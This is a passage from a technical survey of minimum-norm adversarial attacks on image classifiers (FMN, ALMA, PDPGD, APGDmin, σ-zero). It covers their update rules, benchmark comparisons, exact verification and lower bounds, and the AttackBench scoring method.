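$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases} \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + m/\|g\|_q & \text{if no image so far was adversarial} \\ (1+\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if an earlier image was, but this one is not} \\ \min\big((1-\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1},\ \|\delta^{\text{best}}\|_p\big) & \text{if this image is adversarial} \end{cases}$$

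Here $\delta^{\text{best}}$ is the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and $q$ is the dual exponent from Hölder's inequality. FMN then takes a step of ℓ2 length $\alpha_k$ that lowers the margin, projects the perturbation into the ball of radius $\epsilon_k$ and clips the pixels to [0, 1].

The margin replaces DDN's cross-entropy loss, which can saturate when the network is very confident.

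The first line of the formula removes DDN's preset starting radius. The term $m/\|g\|_q$ is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary. In the curved example, $f = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$ with the input at the origin, it gives 0.894, the length of DeepFool's first step. Removing the preset radius helps more when the boundary is close, as on the undefended ResNet-50, but it seems to save steps more than it improves the result. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) drops the estimate from its later version of FMN because, in preliminary experiments, the estimate sped up the first steps without substantially changing the outcome.

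The radius steps also shrink. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, γ falls from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 along half a cosine wave, so the last steps change the radius by only 0.01%. Shrinking the steps can't remove much error by itself, because DDN's fixed 5% steps already come within about 0.25% of the boundary once the direction has settled.

The last major change is from a sphere to a ball. DDN rescales every perturbation to the chosen radius, whereas FMN leaves a perturbation alone if it is already shorter. In ℓ2 this matters only when a gradient step ends inside the ball, because a step that ends outside lands on the sphere either way. It matters much more in other norms. Multiplying a perturbation by a constant doesn't change how many pixels it alters, for example, so rescaling cannot reduce an ℓ0 norm at all. FMN uses a different projection for each norm. Here is what each does to the perturbation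 (0.5, −0.3, 0.1):

| Norm | Radius | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | Keep the largest components | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | Reduce every component by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |
| ℓ2 | 0.3 | Scale the whole perturbation down | (0.254, −0.152, 0.051) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | Cut off whatever exceeds the radius | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) |

None of this helps FMN choose between parts of the boundary that are far apart. In the earlier three-class example, class B had the higher logit but class C had the nearer boundary. FMN's margin involves only the most likely wrong class, so from the origin it moves toward B, as DDN does, and ends with a perturbation 43% longer than necessary. FMN can optionally start from an image of a different class, find the boundary between the two images with a ten-step binary search, and continue from there, which may lead it to a nearer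 part of the boundary.

### How FMN compared with DDN

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1,000 forward passes per run. The four were DDN, FAB, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the Brendel and Bethge attack (BB), which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original.

They tuned every attack in two ways. In per-input tuning, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on each image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. In per-dataset tuning, they used the one configuration that worked best over all the images. The table gives median ℓ2 norms for untargeted attacks, with the per-input result first and the per-dataset result second.

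| Network | FAB | BB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.45 / 1.54 | 1.43 / 1.75 | 1.46 / 1.47 | 1.41 / 1.61 |
| MNIST, PGD-trained (ℓ∞) | 1.36 / 1.59 | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 1.23 / 1.42 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.62 / 2.81 | 2.61 / 3.02 | 2.56 / 2.62 | 2.50 / 2.61 |
| MNIST, IBP-trained | 2.97 / 16.30 | 1.61 / 4.57 | 0.79 / 1.15 | 0.94 / 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained (ℓ∞) | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.67 |
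| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data (ℓ∞) | 0.72 / 1.11 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 1.10 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

With per-input tuning, FMN had the smallest median perturbation, or tied for it, on six of the seven networks. With one configuration per dataset, which is closer to how people use these attacks, FMN and DDN each did better on three networks and tied on the seventh. FMN therefore improved little on DDN in ℓ2. DDN is also sensitive to its starting radius, but the comparison makes this harder to see because the researchers tried five values, from 0.03 to 3.

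The IBP-trained network is the exception under per-input tuning, with a median of 0.79 for DDN and 0.94 for FMN. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hamper FMN's first steps. In a flat region, $\|g\|_q$ is close to zero, so the estimated radius is also far too large. Per-input tuning cut the median on this network by 31% for DDN and 40% for FMN, so a single run of either attack can return a perturbation much larger than the minimum.

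FMN's main advantage is in the other norms. With one configuration for the whole dataset, BB changed a median of 152 pixels on the PGD-trained MNIST network, compared with 33 for FMN. In ℓ1, the medians were 49.8 for BB, 225.7 for FAB and 4.18 for FMN. The competing attacks found comparably small perturbations only with settings tuned for each image. BB then needed 8 pixels and FMN 9, and in ℓ1 FAB came within 5% of FMN. In ℓ∞ with per-input tuning, the medians of FAB, BB and FMN were within 8% of each other on every network, and BB was slightly better than FMN on two MNIST networks. With one configuration per dataset, FMN had the smallest median on six of the seven networks, and FAB's was more than twice as large on the IBP-trained one (0.900 against 0.408).

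FMN was also fast. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it took about 25 milliseconds per forward pass in ℓ2, about the same as DDN. In ℓ∞ it took 25 milliseconds, compared with 61 for BB and 85 for FAB, both of which solve a harder problem at each step.

The number of queries needed to come within 10% of the final median varied much more between networks:

| Network | FAB | BB | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
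| MNIST, undefended | 14 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| MNIST, PGD-trained (ℓ∞) | 60 | 24 | 136 | 94 |
| MNIST, IBP-trained | 532 | 337 | 474 | 190 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained (ℓ∞) | 18 | 22 | 13 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 14 | 22 | 4 | 7 |

These figures measure progress towards the value reached after 1,000 queries, so an attack that stalls early at a poor result looks fast. They also come from the best of 10 to 16 runs but count the queries of only one run. Even so, they show that 1,000 steps are far more than an attack needs on an easy network and may be barely enough on a hard one.

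### ALMA: correcting the penalty weight during the run

DDN and FMN avoid the penalty weight by working with a radius. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, kept the penalty and removed the search for its weight. Their attack, ALMA, uses the augmented Lagrangian method, an established technique for minimising one function while keeping another below zero. It minimises

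$$D(x+\delta,\, x) + P(y;\, \rho, \mu), \qquad P(y;\, \rho, \mu) = \begin{cases} \mu y + \mu\rho y^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 y^3 & \text{if } y \ge 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu y}{1-\rho y} & \text{if } y < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original image and $y$ is a version of the margin, positive while the label is right. The multiplier $\mu$ plays the part of Carlini and Wagner's $c$. The penalty parameter $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty bends.

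The slope of $P$ is μ at $y = 0$, larger when $y$ is positive, and smaller when $y$ is negative. The method replaces the weight μ with the slope of $P$ at the current image. The weight therefore rises if the image still has the right label, falls if the image is well past the boundary, and stays the same if the image is on the boundary.

The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows the correction at work. Its margin at (0.5, 0.5) is 1, and reducing the margin to $y$ takes a perturbation of length $(1-y)/5$. Suppose the method minimises the squared length plus $P$ exactly, with $\rho = 1$, and then updates μ. Starting from $\mu = 1$:

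| Round | μ | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.202 |

The length approaches the true minimum of 0.2, and μ approaches 0.08, the threshold derived earlier for $c$ on this image. On another image, μ would approach a different value, again with no search by the user. The Carlini and Wagner attack adjusts $c$ using only whether a given value succeeded, while this method also uses the size of the remaining margin to set how far the weight moves.

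The textbook method still needs a complete minimisation in every round, which Rony and colleagues found too slow for an attack with a few hundred iterations. ALMA instead updates μ after every gradient step. This made μ fluctuate, so they smoothed it with a moving average. In a 1,000-step run, the new μ is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the slope. On one MNIST image, the smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

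The penalty parameter ρ changes less often. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial image yet and $y$ has fallen by less than 5%. A steeper penalty helps the attack reach the boundary but tends to make the final perturbation larger.

Two further details make ALMA less dependent on the network. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect. It also keeps the step size fixed until it finds an adversarial image, then gradually reduces it to a hundredth of its starting value.

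The ALMA paper reports tests on four MNIST networks, three CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. The table gives the geometric mean across networks of the median ℓ2 norms, and success rates where they fell well short of 100%. The FAB, FMN and DDN rows are for 1,000 iterations.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Forward passes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | – (40%) | 0.40 | 0.57 | 78,081 |
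| DDN | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 1.77 (96%) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 2,001 |
| FMN | 1.77 (96%) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| AutoPGD with binary search | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 5,345 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

ALMA matched the full Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 iterations, about 1/780 of the forward passes, and beat it with 1,000. Only AutoPGD, repeated at many radii, did as well or slightly better on the two harder datasets, and it needed at least five times as many passes. (The Carlini and Wagner attack's 40% on MNIST is mostly an artefact of the geometric mean, since the attack succeeded on only 3% of images for one of the four networks, an IBP-trained one.)

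On MNIST, 100 iterations were too few. ALMA's median perturbation was 48% larger with 100 iterations than with 1,000, while DDN's was only 16% larger, at 1.86. DDN was therefore the better attack at 100 iterations. With 1,000, the two had the same median, but only ALMA succeeded on every image.

ALMA's ℓ1 version is less convincing. Its median perturbation on ImageNet was 12.10, against 7.58 for FMN. Rony and colleagues point out that FMN failed on about 6% of the images, but so few failures can hardly explain such a large gap between the medians.

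The main advantage of a penalty is that it works with any differentiable distance, whereas DDN and FMN need a projection, which has a simple form only for some norms. ALMA can also minimise CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. For CIEDE2000, ALMA found smaller distances than a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the same measure, on both CIFAR-10 (0.78 against 0.93) and ImageNet (0.63 against 1.39). For LPIPS, it did better on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10.

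### Primal-dual attacks

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the choice of weight as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation and minimises

$$\lambda_1 \|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log(1 + e^{m}), \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1,$$

while the other chooses the weights. The second player looks only at the label. If the label is still right, $\lambda_2$ grows and the next step concentrates on the boundary. If the label is wrong, $\lambda_2$ shrinks and the next step concentrates on size. Both players move at every iteration, so primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) needs no restarts to find the weight. Compared with ALMA, the rule uses less information, because it ignores how large the remaining margin is.

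PDGD differentiates the norm, which works well in ℓ2 but poorly elsewhere. The gradient of the ℓ0 norm is zero almost everywhere, and the ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a component is zero, which is exactly where a sparse solution should end up. The proximal version, PDPGD, therefore takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a proximal operator, which finds the best compromise between a small norm and staying close to the point just reached:

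$$\text{prox}_{\lambda}(v) = \arg\min_{u}\ \lambda\|u\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2 .$$

In ℓ1, this operator moves every component towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2 it turns (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) into (0.3, −0.1, 0), the same result as FMN's projection in the earlier table. FMN's projection derives the amount to subtract from a fixed radius, whereas PDPGD fixes that amount directly, and the size of the perturbation follows from it. In ℓ0, the operator sets every component with magnitude below $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A variant for colour images keeps or removes all three channels of a pixel together.

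Matyasko and Chau compared their attacks with others on nine networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Their attacks gave the lowest robust accuracy, averaged over five values of ε, in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and norm. In the twelfth, ℓ∞ on ImageNet, PGD's average was 0.15 points lower. The margin was large for sparse perturbations. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ0, their attack left 25.0% accuracy and the best competitor left 30.5%. In ℓ2, their attack left 35.9%, compared with 36.6% for FAB and 37.8% for DDN.

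That ℓ2 result took 100 random starts and 10,054 seconds for 1,000 images, whereas DDN ran once and took 165 seconds. With ten starts, the primal-dual attack left 36.1% in 1,157 seconds, which was 1.7 points better than DDN but took seven times as long. On MNIST, the primal-dual attack was both stronger and faster than DDN. Ten starts left 33.9% in 122 seconds, while DDN left 42.8% after 10,000 iterations and 254 seconds. Most of the difference came from the network trained with ℓ∞ attacks, where restarts also helped FAB so much. Matyasko and Chau did not test FMN or ALMA.

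Their experiments may also help explain DDN's poor ImageNet results elsewhere. They ran DDN with starting radii of 0.1 and 1 and with three values of γ. On the undefended ImageNet network, DDN's mean perturbation was then 0.40, only 5% larger than the 0.38 of their own attack with ten starts. This fits the suspicion that a starting radius of 1 is too large for such networks, but they also used a different implementation of DDN, so the radius may not be the only cause.

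### APGDmin: a fixed-budget attack with a moving budget

In the ALMA paper's tests, AutoPGD with binary search had the smallest median perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it repeats a fixed-budget attack for each radius it tries. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin, which changes the radius within one run.

The attack starts from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After each step it follows FMN's rule, shrinking the radius towards the size of the best perturbation found if the current image is adversarial and enlarging it otherwise. These changes in radius get smaller along a cosine curve. Everything else comes from AutoPGD, including the checkpoints at which the attack halves its step size and returns to the best adversarial image.

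AutoPGD is designed for a constant radius, so when the radius changes, APGDmin multiplies the step size by $\epsilon_{t+1}/\epsilon_t$. If the step is 0.2 at a radius of 1, it becomes 0.02 when the radius reaches 0.1, and remains a fifth of the radius. DDN does not rescale its step this way, so its early steps can overwhelm the existing perturbation when the boundary is close.

A valid ℓ1 perturbation must lie in the ℓ1 ball and keep every pixel in its valid range. FMN projects into the ball and then clips, which may not give the nearest point that meets both conditions. The ℓ1 version of APGDmin computes the exact projection onto the set of points that meet both. It also updates only some of the components at each step, without momentum.

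Scionis and colleagues ran APGDmin for 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes, with either cross-entropy or a scaled logit difference as its loss. Their selection procedure included it in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ensembles, which means it finds some perturbations that the other attacks miss. They do not report its median perturbation size separately, so it is unclear whether it is better than FMN or ALMA when an evaluator can run only one attack.

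### Sparse perturbations

FMN extends to ℓ0 by keeping the largest components after each step, but this was never a method designed for sparsity. σ-zero, from Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so gradient descent can gradually remove the small ones. On its own it still leaves many tiny changes, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold serves the same purpose as FMN's radius. σ-zero raises it when the current image is adversarial and lowers it when the image is not. With 1,000 steps each on an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values and FMN changed 52.

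On that network, an ℓ1 attack called EAD changed a median of 800 values. A small total change can be spread over many values, which is one reason to be careful about calling ℓ1 attacks sparse. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) examined this more directly in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They limited how much any one value could change while keeping the same ℓ1 budget, and ran FMN, SLIDE (an older attack) and a version of AutoPGD under both limits together.

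Normally trained networks remained almost as easy to attack when the change to each value was capped. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, attacks capped at 32 pixel levels or fewer kept a median of 97% of their original success. With a cap of eight levels, FMN's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell only from 89.7% to 88.8%, and the typical perturbation changed more than three times as many values. Results for adversarially trained networks varied more.

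This result affects how to interpret an ℓ1 score more than which attack to use. A small ℓ1 distance is not evidence that the network depends on a few fragile pixels, because a spread-out change of the same total size often fools it too. The study does not apply to σ-zero, which directly minimises the number of changed values. The study also measures success within fixed perturbation budgets, not the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

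In one of its results, AutoPGD succeeded against a vision transformer on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.3% with a cap of four levels. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap also satisfies the original constraint, so the uncapped attack must have missed adversarial examples within its constraint. As Shirian and colleagues note, such an increase comes from the limits of the optimiser, not from a stronger threat.

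### What still needs tuning

The attacks in this section all avoid a separate search for the penalty weight, but most still have settings that affect the result.

| Attack | How it controls size | Norms | Settings to choose | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | Radius starts at 1 and changes by 5% per step | ℓ2 | Starting radius, γ | 100–1,000 |
| FMN | Radius starts from a linear estimate, then changes by shrinking percentages | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Starting step size, starting γ | 100–1,000 |
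| ALMA | Multiplier changes at every step, penalty parameter every ten steps if needed | ℓ1, ℓ2 and other differentiable distances | Size of the first step, smoothing | 100–1,000 |
| PDGD | Weights change at every step according to the label | ℓ2 | Learning rate | 500 per start |
| PDPGD | Same as PDGD, with a proximal step for the norm | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Learning rate | 500 per start |
| APGDmin | FMN's radius rule, with AutoPGD's steps | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Loss function | 500 |
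| σ-zero | Threshold for removing small changes rises and falls | ℓ0 | Defaults for every network | 1,000 |

FMN's starting step size is the most awkward of these settings. FMN scales every gradient to the same ℓ2 length, whatever norm it minimises. A step of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only 0.018, so Pintor and colleagues tried starting steps of 10, 100 and 1,000 for the ℓ∞ attack.

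Mura and colleagues fixed this problem by scaling the step in the norm under attack, which in ℓ∞ means moving every value by the same amount. They then automated the remaining choices with HO-FMN, which lets the user swap FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, and tunes each combination by Bayesian optimisation. It runs FMN with a few settings, fits a statistical model that predicts the median perturbation from the settings, and uses the model to pick the next settings to try. They report that HO-FMN finds smaller perturbations than competing attacks on 12 robust models. But every trial is a complete FMN run on a set of validation images, and the tuning has to start again for each new network, so HO-FMN suits a careful evaluation of one model better than a quick comparison of many.

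## Measuring accuracy against the true minimum and at equal cost

Nearly every error reported so far is the gap between one attack and a better attack. The better attack may also have missed the minimum, so the real errors could be larger. For a small enough network, a solver can compute the true minimum, which lets us measure the real errors directly.

### How an exact solver works

A ReLU network becomes linear once a solver fixes which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero). The resulting linear problem can be solved exactly, but the large number of possible on/off patterns makes it difficult to cover them all.

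Take a network with a single input $x$, originally 0, and the margin

$$m(x) = 0.5 - \text{ReLU}(2x) + \text{ReLU}(x).$$

When both units are on, the margin is $0.5 - x$, which reaches zero at $x = 0.5$. When both are off, the margin stays at 0.5. The mixed patterns cannot occur because both units switch on at the same point. The minimal perturbation is therefore exactly 0.5. A network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ patterns, so a solver must rule out most of them without checking each one.

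Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unit a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $z$ lies between known limits $l$ and $u$, its output $y$ must satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Every constraint is linear, so a standard mixed-integer solver can minimise the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation subject to them. If it finishes, it returns the nearest adversarial example along with a proof that no closer one exists.

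The limits $l$ and $u$ determine how long this takes, because a unit whose input cannot change sign within the region being searched needs no variable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 4,804 units each, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. In a network trained to make proofs easy, the inputs to about 121 units per image could change sign, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In a PGD-trained network, the inputs to about 546 units could change sign, and the solver took 136 seconds.

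### Attacks checked against exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far the Carlini and Wagner attack's perturbations were from the minimum size. Their solver, Reluplex, decides whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance, and a binary search over that distance finds the minimum to within 0.001. The network they tested had three layers of 24 units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They targeted all nine wrong labels for each of ten digits, using ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of the attack.

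| Network and norm | Searches finished | Carlini–Wagner mean | True mean | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(In ℓ1 on the normally trained network only six searches finished, too few to use.)

The average gap of 12% is small compared with DeepFool's errors, but some cases were much worse. The true minimum was often 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and for the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target. In the worst cases, gradient descent started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. Taking a small step from the original image towards the true solution first was enough to make it converge to that solution. Random steps did not help much, which is direct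 evidence for the earlier argument that restarts seldom reach a distant part of the boundary.

The first row probably understates the error. The attack's mean perturbation was 0.063 over all 90 searches, which implies a mean of about 0.078 on the 52 that timed out, almost twice the mean on the 38 that finished. The solver finished the searches where the boundary was close, and the gap between the attack's perturbation and the true minimum is unknown for the rest.

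On the 35 cases that finished for both networks, PGD training increased the true mean distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack gave a factor of 4.3 because its errors on the two networks were nearly equal. When that happens, an inaccurate attack still compares models correctly. PGD training also reduced seven of the 35 distances, by 13% on average.

Tjeng and colleagues checked a fixed-budget attack, PGD, in the same way. They resolved every image in the MNIST test set for four networks, each trained to be provably robust at a different ℓ∞ limit.

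| ε | Robust accuracy from PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD's error grew from 0.3 points to almost 10. The attack was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the true distance was just below ε.

Neither team tested DeepFool or DDN, or compared an ℓ2 attack with exact ℓ2 distances. Other papers measure DeepFool and DDN against the best known attack rather than the true minimum, even on small networks.

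Exact answers also remain rare because large networks are hard to verify. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues attempted had 107,496 units, and their solver hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the CIFAR-10 images. But training had favoured provability so heavily that the network misclassified 73% of unperturbed images. Verifiers have since improved. β-CROWN, for example, splits a problem in two according to whether a chosen unit is on or off, which gives tighter bounds on the rest of the network. Even so, in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Brau, Rossolini and colleagues considered complete verification infeasible for networks of ordinary size.

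### Lower bounds

Proving only that no adversarial example exists within some radius takes less computation. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the range of each unit separately. In the one-input example, if $x$ can move by up to $r$, then ReLU(2x) lies between 0 and $2r$ and ReLU(x) between 0 and $r$. The margin is at least $0.5 - 2r$, which is positive for $r < 0.25$. This radius is half the true distance of 0.5 because the method allows ReLU(2x) to be at its maximum while ReLU(x) is zero, although both depend on the same $x$.

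On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ lower bound was less than half the true minimum, and the gap was wider in deeper networks. If an attack finds a perturbation of 0.10 and the certified bound is 0.05, an evaluator cannot tell whether the perturbation is too large or the bound is too low.

Brau and colleagues tried to get a lower bound from an attack itself. With two classes, their method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and follows that straight line to the first point where the label changes. This is DeepFool's first direction with an exact line search. The length of the line, $t$, is an upper bound on the true distance $d$, as for any attack. They then prove that for a smooth classifier there is a radius σ such that every image closer to the boundary than σ satisfies

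$$\frac{t}{\rho} < d \le t .$$

Here ρ can be any number between √2 and 2, and σ depends on the choice. Close to the boundary, the gradient points almost straight at it and the boundary is almost flat, so the line cannot travel much further than necessary before it crosses. They single out ρ ≈ 1.461, for which they can guarantee that

$$\sigma \ \ge\ 0.135 \times \frac{\text{smallest gradient length near the boundary}}{\text{largest curvature of } f}.$$

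The curvature here is the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. In the curved example used throughout, $f = 1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2 - x_2^2$, the line from the origin has length 0.784, which gives a lower bound of 0.784/1.461 = 0.537. The true distance, 0.690, lies between the lower bound and the line's length. But the smallest gradient length is 1 and the curvature is 2, so the guarantee covers only images within about 0.07 of the boundary. The origin is about ten times further away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, although the bound happens to hold there.

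Nobody can compute σ for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimate it from test images as the smallest distance at which the inequality fails. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet the estimate was 0.13, and only about 850 of the 10,000 test images were that close to the boundary. Using an estimate also means the bound is no longer proven. Their "ground truth" is the smallest perturbation found by three attacks, and if all three missed a smaller one, the safe radius is smaller too. When they tested the bound, attacks found adversarial examples below it for at least one supposedly covered image on CIFAR-10 and another on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

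The three attacks were DeepFool, DDN and a penalty method much like Carlini and Wagner's. Their mean ℓ2 distances, for images fairly close to the boundary, were:

| Dataset | DeepFool | DDN, 1,000 steps | Penalty method | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.526 | 1.287 | 1.198 | 1.172 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.318 | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.346 | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| Traffic signs | 1.516 | 1.343 | 1.262 | 1.204 |

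DeepFool's perturbations were 22% to 30% larger than the best of three results, and DDN's were 10% to 19% larger. The penalty method stayed within 5% of the best result in every case, but needed 30,000 to 51,000 evaluations per image.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Comparisons of these attacks often conflict, and a new attack usually does best in the paper that introduces it. On the small CIFAR-10 network in the original DDN experiments, DDN beat the Carlini and Wagner attack, but in the table above, a penalty method similar to Carlini and Wagner's comfortably beats DDN. In the FMN paper, FMN and DDN are about equal in ℓ2, but in the SuperDeepFool paper, DDN's median perturbation on a standard ImageNet network is nearly twice FMN's.

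Cinà and colleagues blame differences in the models, the metrics, the code and the amount of computation. Papers often give every attack the same number of iterations, which doesn't equalize computation because some attacks need more passes per iteration. One iteration of DDN, FMN or ALMA takes one forward and one backward pass. In one of Cinà and colleagues' runs, FAB used 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, consistent with 180 iterations of two forward and nine backward passes each (one backward pass for every wrong class). At that rate, 1,000 iterations would take about 11,000 passes for FAB and 2,000 for DDN. The Carlini and Wagner attack at its full published settings, with 90,000 iterations, would take 180,000 passes.

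### AttackBench: one limit for every attack

AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It counts the passes with a wrapper around the model, which avoids modifying the attack's code. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest adversarial perturbation that passes through it, so the benchmark can use an attack's best result even if the attack's code returns only the last image.

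The benchmark can also evaluate fixed-budget attacks such as AutoPGD. It runs them at ten values of ε, first doubling or halving ε until it has one success and one failure, then using binary search. It splits the 2,000 passes between these runs.

The researchers tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' developers, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. All attacks used their default settings, except that the Carlini and Wagner attack had to fit its search for $c$ into the limit. The rules are the same for every attack and the code is public, but the test is not independent, because several of the researchers had developed attacks in the ranking: Rony worked on DDN and ALMA, Pintor on FMN, and Cinà on σ-zero, which came first in ℓ0.

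### The optimality score on three inputs

For each input, the benchmark keeps the smallest distance that any attack found, $d^*$, and uses it in place of the unknown minimum. The largest of these best distances is $\epsilon_0$. An attack's score compares the area under its robustness curve, up to $\epsilon_0$, with the area under the curve of best distances:

$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{best}}} = \frac{\sum_x \big(\epsilon_0 - \min(d(x), \epsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_x \big(\epsilon_0 - d^*(x)\big)} .$$

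Here $\rho(0)$ is the model's ordinary accuracy. The second form follows from the first if the sums cover only the inputs the model classifies correctly. It adds up the amounts by which the attack's perturbations fall short of $\epsilon_0$, then divides by the largest total available. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best result on every input.

Suppose two attacks run on three inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
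|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.73 |
| Attack B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Best | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1 |

With $\epsilon_0 = 1.0$, the available credit is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1. Attack A gets 0.7 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8 and attack B gets 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9. The hardest input adds nothing to any attack's score, because its best distance sets $\epsilon_0$. Attack A would have the same score if it had failed on that input.

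An attack can also score 98% when its perturbations on some inputs are much more than 2% too large. If we add a fourth input on which both attacks find the same perturbation of size 10, then $\epsilon_0$ is 10 and the scores rise to 0.975 and 0.993, although attack A's perturbations on the first three inputs still add up to 37% more than the best ones.

### How DeepFool, DDN, FMN and ALMA ranked

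Among ℓ2 attacks, DDN ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although its CIFAR-10 average of 92.9% equalled AutoPGD's. The table gives scores in per cent for the five CIFAR-10 models. The DDN and DeepFool implementations are from Foolbox, and the others are from Adversarial Library.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified training | Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | Adversarial training, extra data | k-winners-take-all | Mean |
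|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 83.2 | 92.9 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 81.2 | 90.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
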